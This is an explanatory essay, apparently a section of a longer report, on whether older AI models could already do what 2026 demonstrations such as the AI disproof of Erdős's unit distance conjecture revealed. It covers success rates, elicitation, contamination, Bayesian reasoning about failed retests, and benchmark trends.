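# Did earlier AI models already have the capabilities that recent demonstrations revealed?

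## What it means to say that a model could already do something

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its unreleased AI models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 guess about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Soon afterwards Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, gave a small hint to GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, and got a disproof from it. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* ends its account of Ma's result with the question of what else such models could discover today that nobody has thought to try.

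A language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to produce text, code and mathematics in reply to a prompt. When an AI company shows a new model doing something that no model had done in public, others often run an earlier or smaller model on the same task and report that it can do it too. This section calls such a run a retest. People who accept the result of a retest may still disagree about what follows. Some conclude that the older model had a latent capability, meaning one that ordinary use and testing had not shown. Others reply that the new model's ability really is new, or that the older model succeeded too rarely, or at too high a price, for its ability to matter. The answer affects how fast AI seems to be progressing, because the new model is a smaller advance if the older one could already do most of what it does. It also affects how far anyone can trust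 safety tests, because a test that finds no dangerous ability before release is much less useful if users can bring one out afterwards.

### Why a fixed model has no single level of performance

To build a language model, developers first train a base model, which learns only to predict how a text continues. All later training is called post-training, and it turns the base model into one that answers questions and works on problems. Post-training often includes reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a reward, for example for a correct answer. When training stops, the numbers inside the model (its parameters) no longer change, and one might expect its performance on a given problem to stay the same too.

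A model that can do something doesn't do it on every attempt, partly because of chance. Models produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model turns those scores into probabilities, usually draws the next token at random according to them, and adds it to the text. A long stretch of mathematical reasoning takes many thousands of these draws, and an early one can determine whether the model looks for a proof or a counterexample. Two attempts with the same model and the same prompt can therefore reach different results.

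Performance also depends on what surrounds the model. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify a language model with its parameters and architecture alone. They treat the rest as background conditions, including the wording of the prompt, the rule for choosing tokens, and how software splits text into tokens. All of these can change the result. Harding and Sharadin cite work in which a different way of splitting text significantly raised scores on a set of abstract puzzles. Many evaluations also add a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory, repeated attempts and checks on its work.

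Sometimes a small change in the setup overturns a finding. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) describes a study in which people did better than language models on sentences with clauses nested inside clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, but the models had received none. When a second researcher added a few worked examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

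What a model can do also depends on test-time compute, the computing spent while it works on a task rather than during training. Millière and Rathkopf ran an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing as many times as the user chooses before it answers. It had to fill in what "were too big" in a sentence about someone who makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and has to buy larger jars as a result. After a few rounds the model favoured "jars", which is wrong, and after more rounds it favoured "glow sticks". The only difference was how long the model ran. Test-time compute also matters for much harder tasks, such as the unit distance problem. OpenAI measured success on that problem at various levels of test-time compute, and even at the highest level its internal model solved it only about half the time, according to Understanding AI.

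So a bare statement that "the model can do this" leaves out most of what one needs to know. A more careful statement gives a success rate:

p(model, task, setup, budget)

Here p is the share of independent attempts that succeed, for one model on one task. The setup covers the prompt, the sampling rule, the harness and any information the tester supplies. The budget is the resources each attempt may use. If a harness runs the model a thousand times and submits only the best answer, that counts as one attempt with a large budget, and it will have a different p from a single run. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through better prompts, tools, more attempts or light further training. It is a search for the setup and budget that give the highest p.

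Light further training is an awkward case because it changes the parameters and so, strictly speaking, produces a different model. Harding and Sharadin accept this, but add that if an ability appears after very little training compared with what went into the original model, that is indirect evidence that the original had it.

### Five claims in one phrase

With the success rate in hand, "the old model could already do it" splits into at least five claims.

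- Some input makes the model produce the result. Taken alone this is close to empty, since the input may contain the answer. Anyone can paste in a finished proof and ask for a copy.
- The model produces the result at a low rate. Here the setup does not give the answer away, and p is small but clearly above what guessing would achieve.
- The model produces it reliably, so that a user can expect a success from one attempt or a handful.
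- The model produces it cheaply. The average cost of a success is the price of an attempt divided by p, plus the cost of telling good outputs from bad ones.
- The model produces it with no human steering. Nobody redirects the model halfway or picks out its promising drafts, and nobody supplies a hint, meaning any information in the setup that narrows the search and that the first discoverer did not have.

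A model can be unreliable at a task and still very cheap to use for it. If an attempt costs a cent and a computer can check the answer for free, a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts costs a dollar per success on average. A model that succeeds nine times in ten at $50,000 an attempt is reliable, but few people could afford enough attempts to learn that. Whether a model needs steering is a separate question, because it may be cheap and reliable once someone has told it where to look but have almost no chance of succeeding before then.

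Two people can disagree about whether a model could already do something and both be right. Suppose a new model deciphers a seventeenth-century letter in code, succeeding in eight of ten attempts at $3 each. Ruth gives last year's model the same prompt ten times, gets gibberish every time, and reports that the old model can't do it. Karim runs last year's model 2,000 times at $1 each, using a small program that checks each output against a Latin dictionary and discards the nonsense. Four of the outputs are correct readings of the letter, so he reports that the old model could do it all along.

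Karim's figures put the old model's success rate, p, at about 0.2 percent. At that rate, ten attempts in a row fail 98 percent of the time, so Ruth's result is what we should expect if Karim is right. The old model can decipher the letter without a hint, as Karim says, but it does not do so reliably, as Ruth says, and each reading costs $500, compared with $3.75 for the new model. If each had reported a rate, a setup and a budget, they would have had little to argue about. The main question left would be whether anybody would have spent $2,000 on the letter before the new model had shown that it was readable.

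### What philosophers mean by a capability

The formula measures how often a model succeeds but does not specify how often it must succeed to count as able to do a task. Philosophers have debated since the early twentieth century what it takes for a person to be able to do something, and a few have extended the debate to machines.

Harding and Sharadin start from an old idea about human abilities, that a person can do something if they would succeed were they to try. To apply this to language models, they define "trying" without making any claim about a model's inner life. A model tries to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X. It has the capability to do X if, under some set of background conditions, its attempts reliably succeed across many instances of the task.

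They also offer a test for whether a model is trying. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for the sum of 23 and 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 but stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the plus sign. Now suppose the model is told to output 57 whatever the question, and is then asked for the same sum. Its answer is right but no longer changes with the numbers, so the model is following an instruction and its success is no evidence that it can add. To evaluate a capability, a tester therefore runs many instances under several setups, discards the outputs that are not attempts, and checks whether the remaining attempts reliably succeed under at least one setup.

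Consider a model that disproves a hard conjecture once in a million runs. On Harding and Sharadin's account, whether it has the capability depends on what happened in the other runs. If those were genuine attempts that went wrong, the model is far from reliable and lacks the capability, at least under that setup. If most were refusals, summaries of the literature, or replies that the problem is famous and open, they don't count as attempts, and the model may have succeeded nearly every time it tried. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions when a model tries only on a very narrow range of instances, as it would have here. A retest can still look for the difference, which matters because a model that hardly ever tries may need only a better prompt, while one that always tries and nearly always fails needs more skill.

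Suppose that a model produces a correct disproof once in a million attempts, and that a harness runs it ten million times and uses a proof checker to select correct results. The combined system will produce a disproof more than 99.99 percent of the time. If the harness counts as a background condition, the model has the capability after all. Harding and Sharadin call the boundary of a model largely a matter of convention. They suggest that features which stay the same in every evaluation belong to the model, and that a sufficiently complex arrangement of model calls amounts to a new model. That is sensible, but it means the definition alone cannot settle the one-in-a-million case without specifying how many runs the model is allowed.

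Probability also enters Harding and Sharadin's account at another point. Training might stop a model from ever attempting some harmful task, under any prompt. Most people would then say that the training had removed the ability, even if the model would still succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge this problem and mention a possible fix, which is to ask which actions are practically available to the model. They measure availability by the probability that the model produces outputs that count as performing the action.

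*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability by a model's probability of succeeding at a task within a limit on computing. Below a threshold close to zero, success is practically impossible. Above a second, much higher threshold, the model has a stable capability, as distinct from what the paper calls "lucky guesses". Results between the two thresholds are unstable. A success rate of one in a million could count as unstable or as practically impossible, depending on where the lower threshold is set. No fact about models determines either threshold. The upper one may have to be very low for a harmful ability. Harding and Sharadin note that with something like hate speech, evaluators may worry if the model produces it in any situation at all.

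Another approach, from psychology, distinguishes what a system knows (its competence) from what it does (its performance). *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies this distinction, which the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in the 1960s, to machines. Various constraints can hold performance below competence. For example, a native English speaker may blurt out "swimmed" despite knowing that the past tense of "swim" is "swam".

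Psychologists test whether a failure comes from missing competence or from some other constraint by removing the constraint. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But when experimenters showed them puppet shows, which they could watch without using their hands, the babies stared longer at objects that floated with nothing under them, so they already knew that unsupported objects fall. In other cases, the failure persists. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, and the shape of their vocal tract might be the reason, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky with sign language instead. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. A failure that remains after the obvious constraint is removed is much better evidence that the competence is missing.

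Firestone's approach to the one-in-a-million model would be to relax its constraints and see whether its success rate changes. If more thinking time or a clearer prompt lifts p from one in a million to one in two, the problem was performance. If p stays the same after serious effort, the model resembles Nim. This is good advice for experimenters, but it is less helpful as a definition, because it sets no rate at which competence begins and because a long task can blur the distinction between competence and performance. If a proof takes 131 steps and a model gets each one right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, it will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. At 99 percent per step, it would complete the proof about once in four attempts. The first model seems competent at any given step, yet it would be odd to call it competent at the whole proof.

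In both accounts, a capability also covers a kind of task. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) similarly treats it as a stable pattern across groups of similar test items. The unit distance conjecture is one item, so a disproof from an older model, even a repeatable one, does not show how that model would do on other open problems of similar difficulty, which is usually what people want to know when they ask whether it was already capable of research mathematics.

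### Why a success proves more than a failure

A single success that luck and leaked answers can't explain shows that a model can do a task in at least one setup. Even a thousand failures don't show that it can't, because each might be due to the prompt, the sampling rule, the budget or the harness, and there are always more of these to try. Users of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, learned this early on, when they found that it did far better at arithmetic once they put commas into the long numbers.

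Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models draw inferences about competence in only one direction, from bad performance to missing competence. They list other reasons a model can fail. The test may demand a second skill, as when it asks a model to judge which of two sentences is better English. Models often do better when researchers compare the probabilities they assign to the two sentences instead. The model may also be allowed too little computation to complete the task. Or two mechanisms inside the model may interfere with each other. For example, small networks trained on a type of arithmetic can contain a sound general method while memorised answers still cause errors.

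People on both sides of the dispute can overuse this asymmetry, which holds only for claims of the form "there is some setup in which the model succeeds". For a claim about one named setup and budget, failures count just as successes do, and a thousand failures in a row are strong evidence that p is not, say, one in a hundred. A single success also doesn't establish that a model is reliable or cheap. If someone answers every failed retest by supposing that an untried prompt would work, no evidence could count against their claim. Nim's case is a better guide, since failures gain weight as testers remove the likely obstacles one by one.

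Treating a success as evidence of a capability also requires ruling out other explanations, starting with blind guessing. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and draws every token at random from its vocabulary. UNIFORM has some chance of writing any given text, including a correct disproof of any false conjecture. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of writing a particular 1,000-token text is one in 10 to the power of 5,000. If any non-zero chance of success were enough for a capability, UNIFORM would have nearly every capability, and the word would be useless.

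Real cases are less extreme, and the size of p means little without the success rate of guessing on the same task. A model that finds a six-digit code once in a million attempts does no better than random guessing, so the result shows no ability. The same success rate would be remarkable, though perhaps not useful, if the task were to write a ten-page proof that survives a line-by-line check, because guessing would never produce one in the lifetime of the universe.

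A model can also appear capable of a task because it has memorised the answers. Harding and Sharadin cite evidence from a study of causal reasoning that GPT-4 had largely memorised one of the standard sets of test questions. Researchers call it contamination when a task's solution is in a model's training data or in sources that it can search during the test. Retests of older models are especially prone to contamination, because the newer model's answer is often online by the time anyone tries the older one.

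## The case that earlier models could already do it

On May 23, 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its disproof, the neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel published *Dumbo Could Already Fly* in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. Hoel calls the disproof historic and accepts that an AI found it. He objects to the conclusion people drew from it, that OpenAI's new internal model was more capable than earlier ones. That conclusion depends on a comparison between models, and OpenAI had demonstrated only the new one.

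In outline, his argument runs as follows.

1. A demonstration shows that a new model has a new capability only if earlier models fail at the same task.
2. OpenAI announced its disproof without showing that earlier models fail.
3. Without that control, other explanations remain open. OpenAI may have searched through many problems until it got a hit, something about this problem may have made it unusually easy, or OpenAI may have become slightly better at elicitation.
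4. A model already on sale has since produced the same disproof with very little help.
5. So the disproof does not show that the new model can do something its predecessors could not.

Xiao Ma's retest used GPT-5.5, the model already on sale. Hoel read the transcript and thought the help given to the model was so slight that anyone could automate it. His title compares that help to the feather that Dumbo, the flying elephant in the Disney film, wrongly believes he needs to fly. On this view, the new model's advance was to succeed without the help. Hoel then asks about GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3. He grants that some earlier version could never have found the disproof, but says that nobody knows which.

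People who don't want to play down AI's results have also complained about missing controls. The mathematician Terence Tao told the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that most evidence about AI and research mathematics had not come from controlled conditions. Adamczewski and Bloom take up his complaint in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), pointing out that companies announce successes and not failures, so outsiders can't work out a success rate. Companies also often leave out the number of attempts and the cost. Because nobody systematically runs different models on the same problems, nobody knows when models first became able to prove these results.

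Some of Hoel's alternative explanations fit the unit distance case better than others. A lucky draw is unlikely, since OpenAI's internal model solved the problem in about half its attempts at the highest level of test-time compute. Search across problems is more plausible, because a company that runs a model on hundreds of problems will find the ones that suit it. The problem may also have suited a machine. In Alon, Bloom and colleagues' *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (2026), Timothy Gowers recalls his relief on learning that the model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it. He could imagine a computer reaching a counterexample by trying lots of things and getting lucky, though he doesn't claim this happened. Thomas Bloom was less surprised once he saw that the construction was a natural generalisation of Erdős's own. Neither thought the disproof was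 easy by human standards, and Gowers would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation.

If nobody has tested the earlier models, nobody knows whether they would succeed or fail. Near the end of the essay, Hoel goes further and writes that discoveries without controls give no information about new capabilities. This is too strong, because a discovery gives no information only if an earlier model with the same list of problems and the same money was just as likely to make it. Ma's result makes such equal odds more believable for one model and one problem, though GPT-5.5 had a hint.

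Hoel concedes that the internal model is probably better on some mathematics benchmarks. He says much the same of Mythos, an Anthropic model whose release the company restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. He accepts that AI may surpass most or all people intellectually within a few years, and he calls his own essay "cope". He also raises a difficulty for his own view: if existing models were already very close to results like this, why weren't many more problems being solved?

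In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 papers of AI-generated results, including a method for computing Fourier transforms that is, in theory, very slightly faster than the standard one. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who absorb these papers' ideas could do all sorts of new things with them. But OpenAI had newer models by then, so we can't tell from the release whether the models from May could have produced the same papers.

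### Scarce attention

Hoel argues that earlier models could have had such abilities without anyone noticing, because hardly anyone had looked. There are far more open problems, and far more code, than anyone has seriously tried a model on. When a company with money, staff and computing power finally makes the effort, the model seems to have improved greatly, although some or all of the improvement comes from the extra effort. Hoel suspects that this explains part of the Mythos story. People seldom spend serious resources looking for ways to break into software, and he writes that existing models could replicate Anthropic's flagship example by searching thoroughly.

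A new model could appear more capable than an old one only because someone tried it on more problems. Bloom runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, and 652 of them were open when he and Adamczewski drew up their test. Suppose that an old model has a 0.5 percent chance of solving any one of these per attempt, and that each attempt costs $300. If ten curious users each try it on one problem, there is a 95 percent chance that all of them fail, and they might reasonably conclude that the model can't do research mathematics. A company that tries all 652 problems spends about $196,000 and can expect about three solutions. If it does this with a new model that is no better than the old one, the public sees the number of solutions rise from none to about three.

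Adamczewski and Bloom saw a similar effect with a single model. They gave a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra one attempt at each of 68 open conjectures, with a limit of $300 per attempt, and it resolved two. They then made more attempts, some with larger budgets or a different setup. By the time they had spent over $220,000, about eleven times the cost of the first run, the same model had resolved five. One of the three new results settled a 1931 problem that Erdős called perhaps his first serious one. Someone who saw only the two totals might have credited the increase to a better model.

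Human attention is scarce as well. Daniel Litt, another contributor to the *Remarks*, says that his own field has so few practitioners that arguably all its problems are short of attention. He contrasts mathematicians, who try to understand a few chosen questions deeply, with AI systems, which have done their best independent work by going through entire lists of problems. Bloom's website gives some idea of what human attention can do. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of its problems moved from "open" to "solved" during 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, although some of the solutions were years old and had only been rediscovered or verified. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, many of the problems that AI solved later were also obscure, and were solved with straightforward changes to well-known techniques.

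The unit distance problem, by contrast, had received plenty of attention, but little of it went into looking for a counterexample. In the *Remarks*, Noga Alon says it would be fair to assume that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. But Bloom thinks most of them had probably tried to prove the conjecture, because Erdős believed it. The Mathematical Association of America's *AI solves an 80 year old Erdős problem* likewise attributes the AI's success to assuming that Erdős was wrong and applying known approaches to look for a counterexample until it found one.

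The same argument came up over lunch at Imperial College London in July 2026, just after OpenAI's model Sol had answered a 60-year-old question of the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck. In a finite group, combining an element with itself as many times as the group has elements always gives the identity. Grothendieck asked whether the same holds for finite group schemes, which are more general objects in algebraic geometry, and Sol found one of order 4 for which it fails. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial, writes in a blog post, *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, that a colleague thought the counterexample was so easy to find that people could not have spent enough time on the problem. Buzzard, who had once worked hard on it for a week, thought the colleague was in denial.

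One expert's week of work shows that mathematicians had not ignored the question, though a week is little compared with 60 years. But the colleague was talking about human effort. Human neglect can explain why a problem remained unsolved, but to show that an older model would have solved it, someone would have to give that model Grothendieck's question.

On the forum Tildes, skybrian posted extracts from Buzzard's piece and added an example of a problem that people clearly had tried to solve. The Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture, about flows through networks, had been open for about 30 years when a mathematician posted a ChatGPT transcript with a counterexample. Someone who had spent many weeks on the conjecture thought that almost every expert on such flows had considered it. One reader joked that the user just kept telling ChatGPT to try again while it replied that it had no breakthrough.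 If the joke is close to the truth, a less persistent user would have given up after the first reply and concluded that the model lacked the ability, when it had hardly attempted the problem.

Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, solved one of Erdős's problems with a ChatGPT Pro subscription. Every other subscriber had access to the same models, so Price's success shows that a publicly available product can have unused abilities. It doesn't show whether earlier models could have solved the problem.

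### Earlier cases of late discovery

The history of language models gives Hoel's side some support. The clearest case is from 2022, when Takeshi Kojima and colleagues published *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They gave arithmetic word problems to a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI was already selling. On MultiArith, a set of problems that take several steps to solve, the model got 17.7 percent right. When the researchers added the sentence "Let's think step by step", it got 78.7 percent right. On GSM8K, a harder set of school problems, the same sentence raised its score from 10.4 to 40.7 percent.

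The model's parameters did not change. The added sentence led it to write out intermediate results, which it could use in the rest of the answer, instead of producing the final number straight away. Anyone who tested it on MultiArith without that sentence would have reported less than a quarter of the score it could reach.

ChatGPT is a looser example. OpenAI released it on November 30, 2022, and a million people signed up within five days. Many of them had never used a language model and took it for a sudden advance. OpenAI had built it from a GPT-3.5 series model that finished training early that year, and developers had been paying to use models from the same series for months. But OpenAI also trained ChatGPT further in conversation, so those developers had not been using quite the same model. Much of what surprised the public was probably available earlier to anyone who wrote careful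 prompts, though nobody measured how much.

In other cases, people inside a company know about an ability but don't think it counts. Andrew Mayne, who worked on the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, describes one in *The Uneven AI Frontier*. GPT-4 could interpret still images, so before the launch Mayne split short videos into frames and gave it the frames together. The model could work out what was happening from the changes between frames, such as which exercise a person was doing. He then used GPT-4 to write a small program that automated this, though it was very slow on long clips.

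Colleagues found this amusing but did not regard it as true video understanding, because the model was only looking at a series of pictures. Mayne suggested mentioning it at the launch, but OpenAI decided not to, partly because of rumours that Google was working on a real video model. Mayne writes that when Google later announced video understanding, its system used the same method. This is one person's recollection, and he admits some disappointment at missing the credit. If it is accurate, the date of Google's announcement does not reliably show when a model could first describe a video. Mayne also wishes he had gone further with his early experiments in getting models to break problems into steps, and says a shortage of attention stopped him.

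Such large gains may be harder to find now, because developers can build a trick that works into the next model. They train current models to reason step by step without being asked, so Kojima's sentence should add much less than it did in 2022. Cases from the early years of prompting may therefore overstate how much capability remains hidden in today's models.

### How common late discovery is

The main objection to this argument is that the cases show that late discovery happens, but not how often. People remember them because they are surprising. For every demonstration that an older model could have matched, there may be ten that it could not, and few people write about those. Retests also suffer from the reporting bias that Tao found in announcements of new results, because people who fail to reproduce a famous result with an old model usually don't post about it.

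To find out how often earlier models could already do what a new demonstration showed, researchers would have to choose the demonstrations before retesting any of them. They might take every result that the leading companies announced as a first during one year. For each, they would run the best models on sale just before the announcement, with a stated budget and no hints, and publish every outcome. The key measure would be the share of demonstrations that the earlier models reproduced at that budget.

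Thirty retests would give a rough answer. If 15 succeeded, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share would run from about a third to two thirds. If none succeeded, the true share would probably be below 10 percent. With 50 successes in 100 retests, the interval would narrow to about 40 to 60 percent. A handful of famous successes can't support such an estimate, because nobody knows how many other attempts failed.

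The main experiment by Adamczewski and Bloom is a step in this direction, although it compares models on open problems rather than on past demonstrations. They gave the same 68 conjectures to Astra, two older OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol), and two Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1). Astra resolved two of them, and the other four models resolved none. This is close to the control that Hoel asked for, and the result counts against his view. Including additional attempts, Astra resolved the two conjectures all ten times it tried, never spending more than $271, so the other models are clearly less reliable on them.

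But each of those models had only one attempt at each conjecture. A model that succeeded a third of the time would still fail at both conjectures 44 percent of the time, and one that succeeded once in twenty attempts would fail at both about 90 percent of the time. Giving Sol fifty attempts at each of the two conjectures, with the same limit of $300 per attempt, would cost at most $30,000.

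## The case that the capability is new

Noam Brown, who leads OpenAI's reasoning team, gave the company's response to the retest. According to Hoel's paraphrase in The Intrinsic Perspective, Brown said that the new model shifts a whole "intelligence curve", which makes results like this one easier to get.

OpenAI's internal model solves the unit distance problem about half the time at the high end of test-time compute. In Brown's view, a newer model succeeds more often than an older one given the same compute, and a single success by the older model does not make their success rates equal. Ma's retest shows that GPT-5.5 can solve the problem with a hint, but the dispute is about how often it succeeds without one at each level of compute.

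A shift in the curve could mean two things. If the older model can reach the same performance at a higher budget, the new model has made an existing ability cheaper. If the older model stays close to zero at every affordable budget, the new model can do something that the older one, in practice, could not. Brown's reply is consistent with both, but the claim that the capability is new requires evidence of the second.

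OpenAI says the internal model is a general-purpose one that it had not trained specifically for mathematics, aimed at this problem or given a harness for searching through proof strategies. If so, better elicitation, one of Hoel's alternative explanations, looks less likely. Another, a search across many problems, remains possible because this problem came up during a broader testing effort.

### Earlier searches that failed

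If earlier models could easily have disproved the unit distance conjecture, someone should have used one to do so before May 2026. People had been trying such models on Erdős's problems. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open ones. According to the website Live in the Future, Bloom showed within days that the model had only found solutions already in the literature. Amateurs like Liam Price also tried the models on these problems. In an online discussion of OpenAI's announcement, one user reported partial results on four Erdős problems from GPT-5.5 Pro, with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Yet the unit distance conjecture remained open until OpenAI's internal model disproved it.

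Bayes' theorem shows how much those failures should count. Take one earlier model and two hypotheses. Either it can disprove the conjecture without a hint, with probability p in each serious attempt, or its chance is practically zero. After n independent attempts that all fail,

odds that it can, after the failures = odds before × (1 − p)^n

Suppose we start at even odds that the model can do the task. The table gives the probability that it can after n failures, for three invented values of p.

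| Failed attempts (n) | p = 1 in 2 | p = 1 in 20 | p = 1 in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| 5 | 3% | 44% | 49% |
| 20 | under 0.1% | 26% | 47% |
| 100 | under 0.1% | 0.6% | 38% |
| 500 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 8% |

Five failed attempts make it very unlikely that a model has a capability that is easy to elicit. They are only weak evidence against a capability that appears once in 200 attempts, and even a hundred failures wouldn't rule that out. So the failures are strong evidence against the claim that anybody could have done this with last year's model, but much weaker evidence against the claim that the model had a small chance of success.

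The result also depends heavily on n, the number of serious attempts on this problem with this model. Nobody knows that number, and the total number of AI runs on Erdős problems is a poor guide to it. If people had made 3,000 serious attempts with one model, spread evenly over the 652 problems on Bloom's list, each problem would have received fewer than five. At p = 1 in 20, that lowers the probability only from 50 to about 44 percent. The unit distance problem's fame may have attracted more attempts than average, or it may have discouraged them, since people hoping to solve a problem with a chatbot have good reason to pick an obscure one.

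Many attempts don't count as serious. A user who asks for a proof of the conjecture is asking the model to prove something false, and a model that replies that the problem is famous and open has barely tried. If a hundred users paste in the same statement and the model assumes each time that Erdős was right, the attempts aren't independent, and a hundred failures provide little more evidence than one. A model may also have produced a correct disproof that the user couldn't check and threw away.

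The research group Epoch AI gives April 23, 2026 as the release date of GPT-5.5, the model that Ma retested, so the public had 27 days to try it before OpenAI's announcement. Failures with GPT-5 in the autumn of 2025 are evidence about that model, not about GPT-5.5. The argument from failed searches is therefore weakest for GPT-5.5, the one earlier model that we know can produce the disproof with some help.

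Even odds may also be the wrong place to start. The Decoder quotes Bloom's view that the unit distance conjecture, like another old problem that an OpenAI model solved later, "turned out to be much easier than expected" and needed no big new theories. Someone who agrees might start at 80 percent. After 20 failures at p = 1 in 20, that person would still be at 59 percent, compared with 26 percent for someone who started at even odds. But if the problem was easy, p was probably higher too, which makes each failure stronger evidence against the earlier models having the capability. At p = 1 in 2, five failures lower 80 percent to 11 percent. It is hard to believe that the problem was easy for earlier models, that many people tried it seriously with them, and that all of them happened to fail. Hoel raised this difficulty for his own view when he asked why more problems weren't being solved.

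### Tests that stay the same while models change

Benchmarks avoid some of these problems, because researchers can give old and new models the same tasks and score them the same way. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in game-like environments whose rules it has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve all the environments, but the leading models scored under 1 percent. Eight months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

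The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. Mazeika and colleagues found in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025) that the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

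These results address part of Hoel's complaint. With a fixed set of tasks, a company can't run its model on hundreds of problems and announce only the ones it solved. Neither the old model nor the new one gets a hint. A lack of attention can't explain the rise either, since testers tried the earlier models on the same tasks and the models failed.

But an older model might do better in a newer harness, or with a prompt that nobody had thought of at the time. Kojima's experiment with GPT-3 shows how misleading a fixed setup can be. If researchers had made the plain prompt the standard one, GPT-3's official score would have stayed at less than a quarter of what it could reach with one extra sentence, and a later model that reasons step by step unprompted would have seemed to make a huge leap. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 30 points higher in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models than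 in the standard one. The Remote Labor Index tests a model together with its harness, so a higher score may reflect improvements in either.

Running the March 2026 models in November's best harness would show how much of the rise came from the models. I would be surprised if that raised their scores from under 1 percent to anywhere near 79 percent, but the published scores don't rule it out.

Developers can also train for a test once they know what it looks like, for example by building practice environments that resemble those in ARC-AGI-3. A model that improves this way has an ability that its predecessor lacked, though that ability may be narrower than the score suggests.

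### Trends across many tests

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score (37 benchmarks, according to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (which write out a long chain of thought before they answer), the best score has risen by 14 points a year. The best score among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year.

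In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that growth in the best score sped up by 90 percent in April 2024. It also finds that growth in the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long they take a human expert.

Both changes came well over a year before the unit distance disproof. They show that models have been improving faster since 2024, which makes it more likely that a 2026 model can do things a 2024 model could not. They don't show a leap in the spring of 2026. Todd asks a separate question, which is whether Mythos, for which Anthropic claimed a leap in security skills, rose above this faster trend.

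Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests the acceleration more carefully, by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each data series and checking how well each one predicted the later part. It covers four measures: the index, METR's time horizon, a combined score on mathematics tests, and WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It found strong evidence of acceleration on the first three. The best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with a one-off jump between them. The line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast.

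WeirdML V2, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under such tight limits, though the data cover only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. When reasoning models arrived, developers changed the models through more reinforcement learning and also let them use far more test-time compute. Some of the acceleration on the other three measures may therefore come from the extra compute used on each answer rather than from changes to the models.

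The industry's best score can also hide what happened at each company. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's. The trend in Anthropic's scores did not change that year. Its slope doubled in late 2025, an increase about the same size as OpenAI's. Nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning reached Anthropic later. If that is right, each company sped up once, and people who saw the second speed-up as a new acceleration of the whole field were mistaken.

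### OpenAI's base models

All these scores depend on prompts, harnesses and budgets. Pretraining loss does not. Researchers measure it on the base model, before any post-training, by checking how well the model predicts text that it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and note the probability it assigns to "chocolate". Do the same for every token in a long text, take the natural logarithm of each probability, average them and reverse the sign:

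loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

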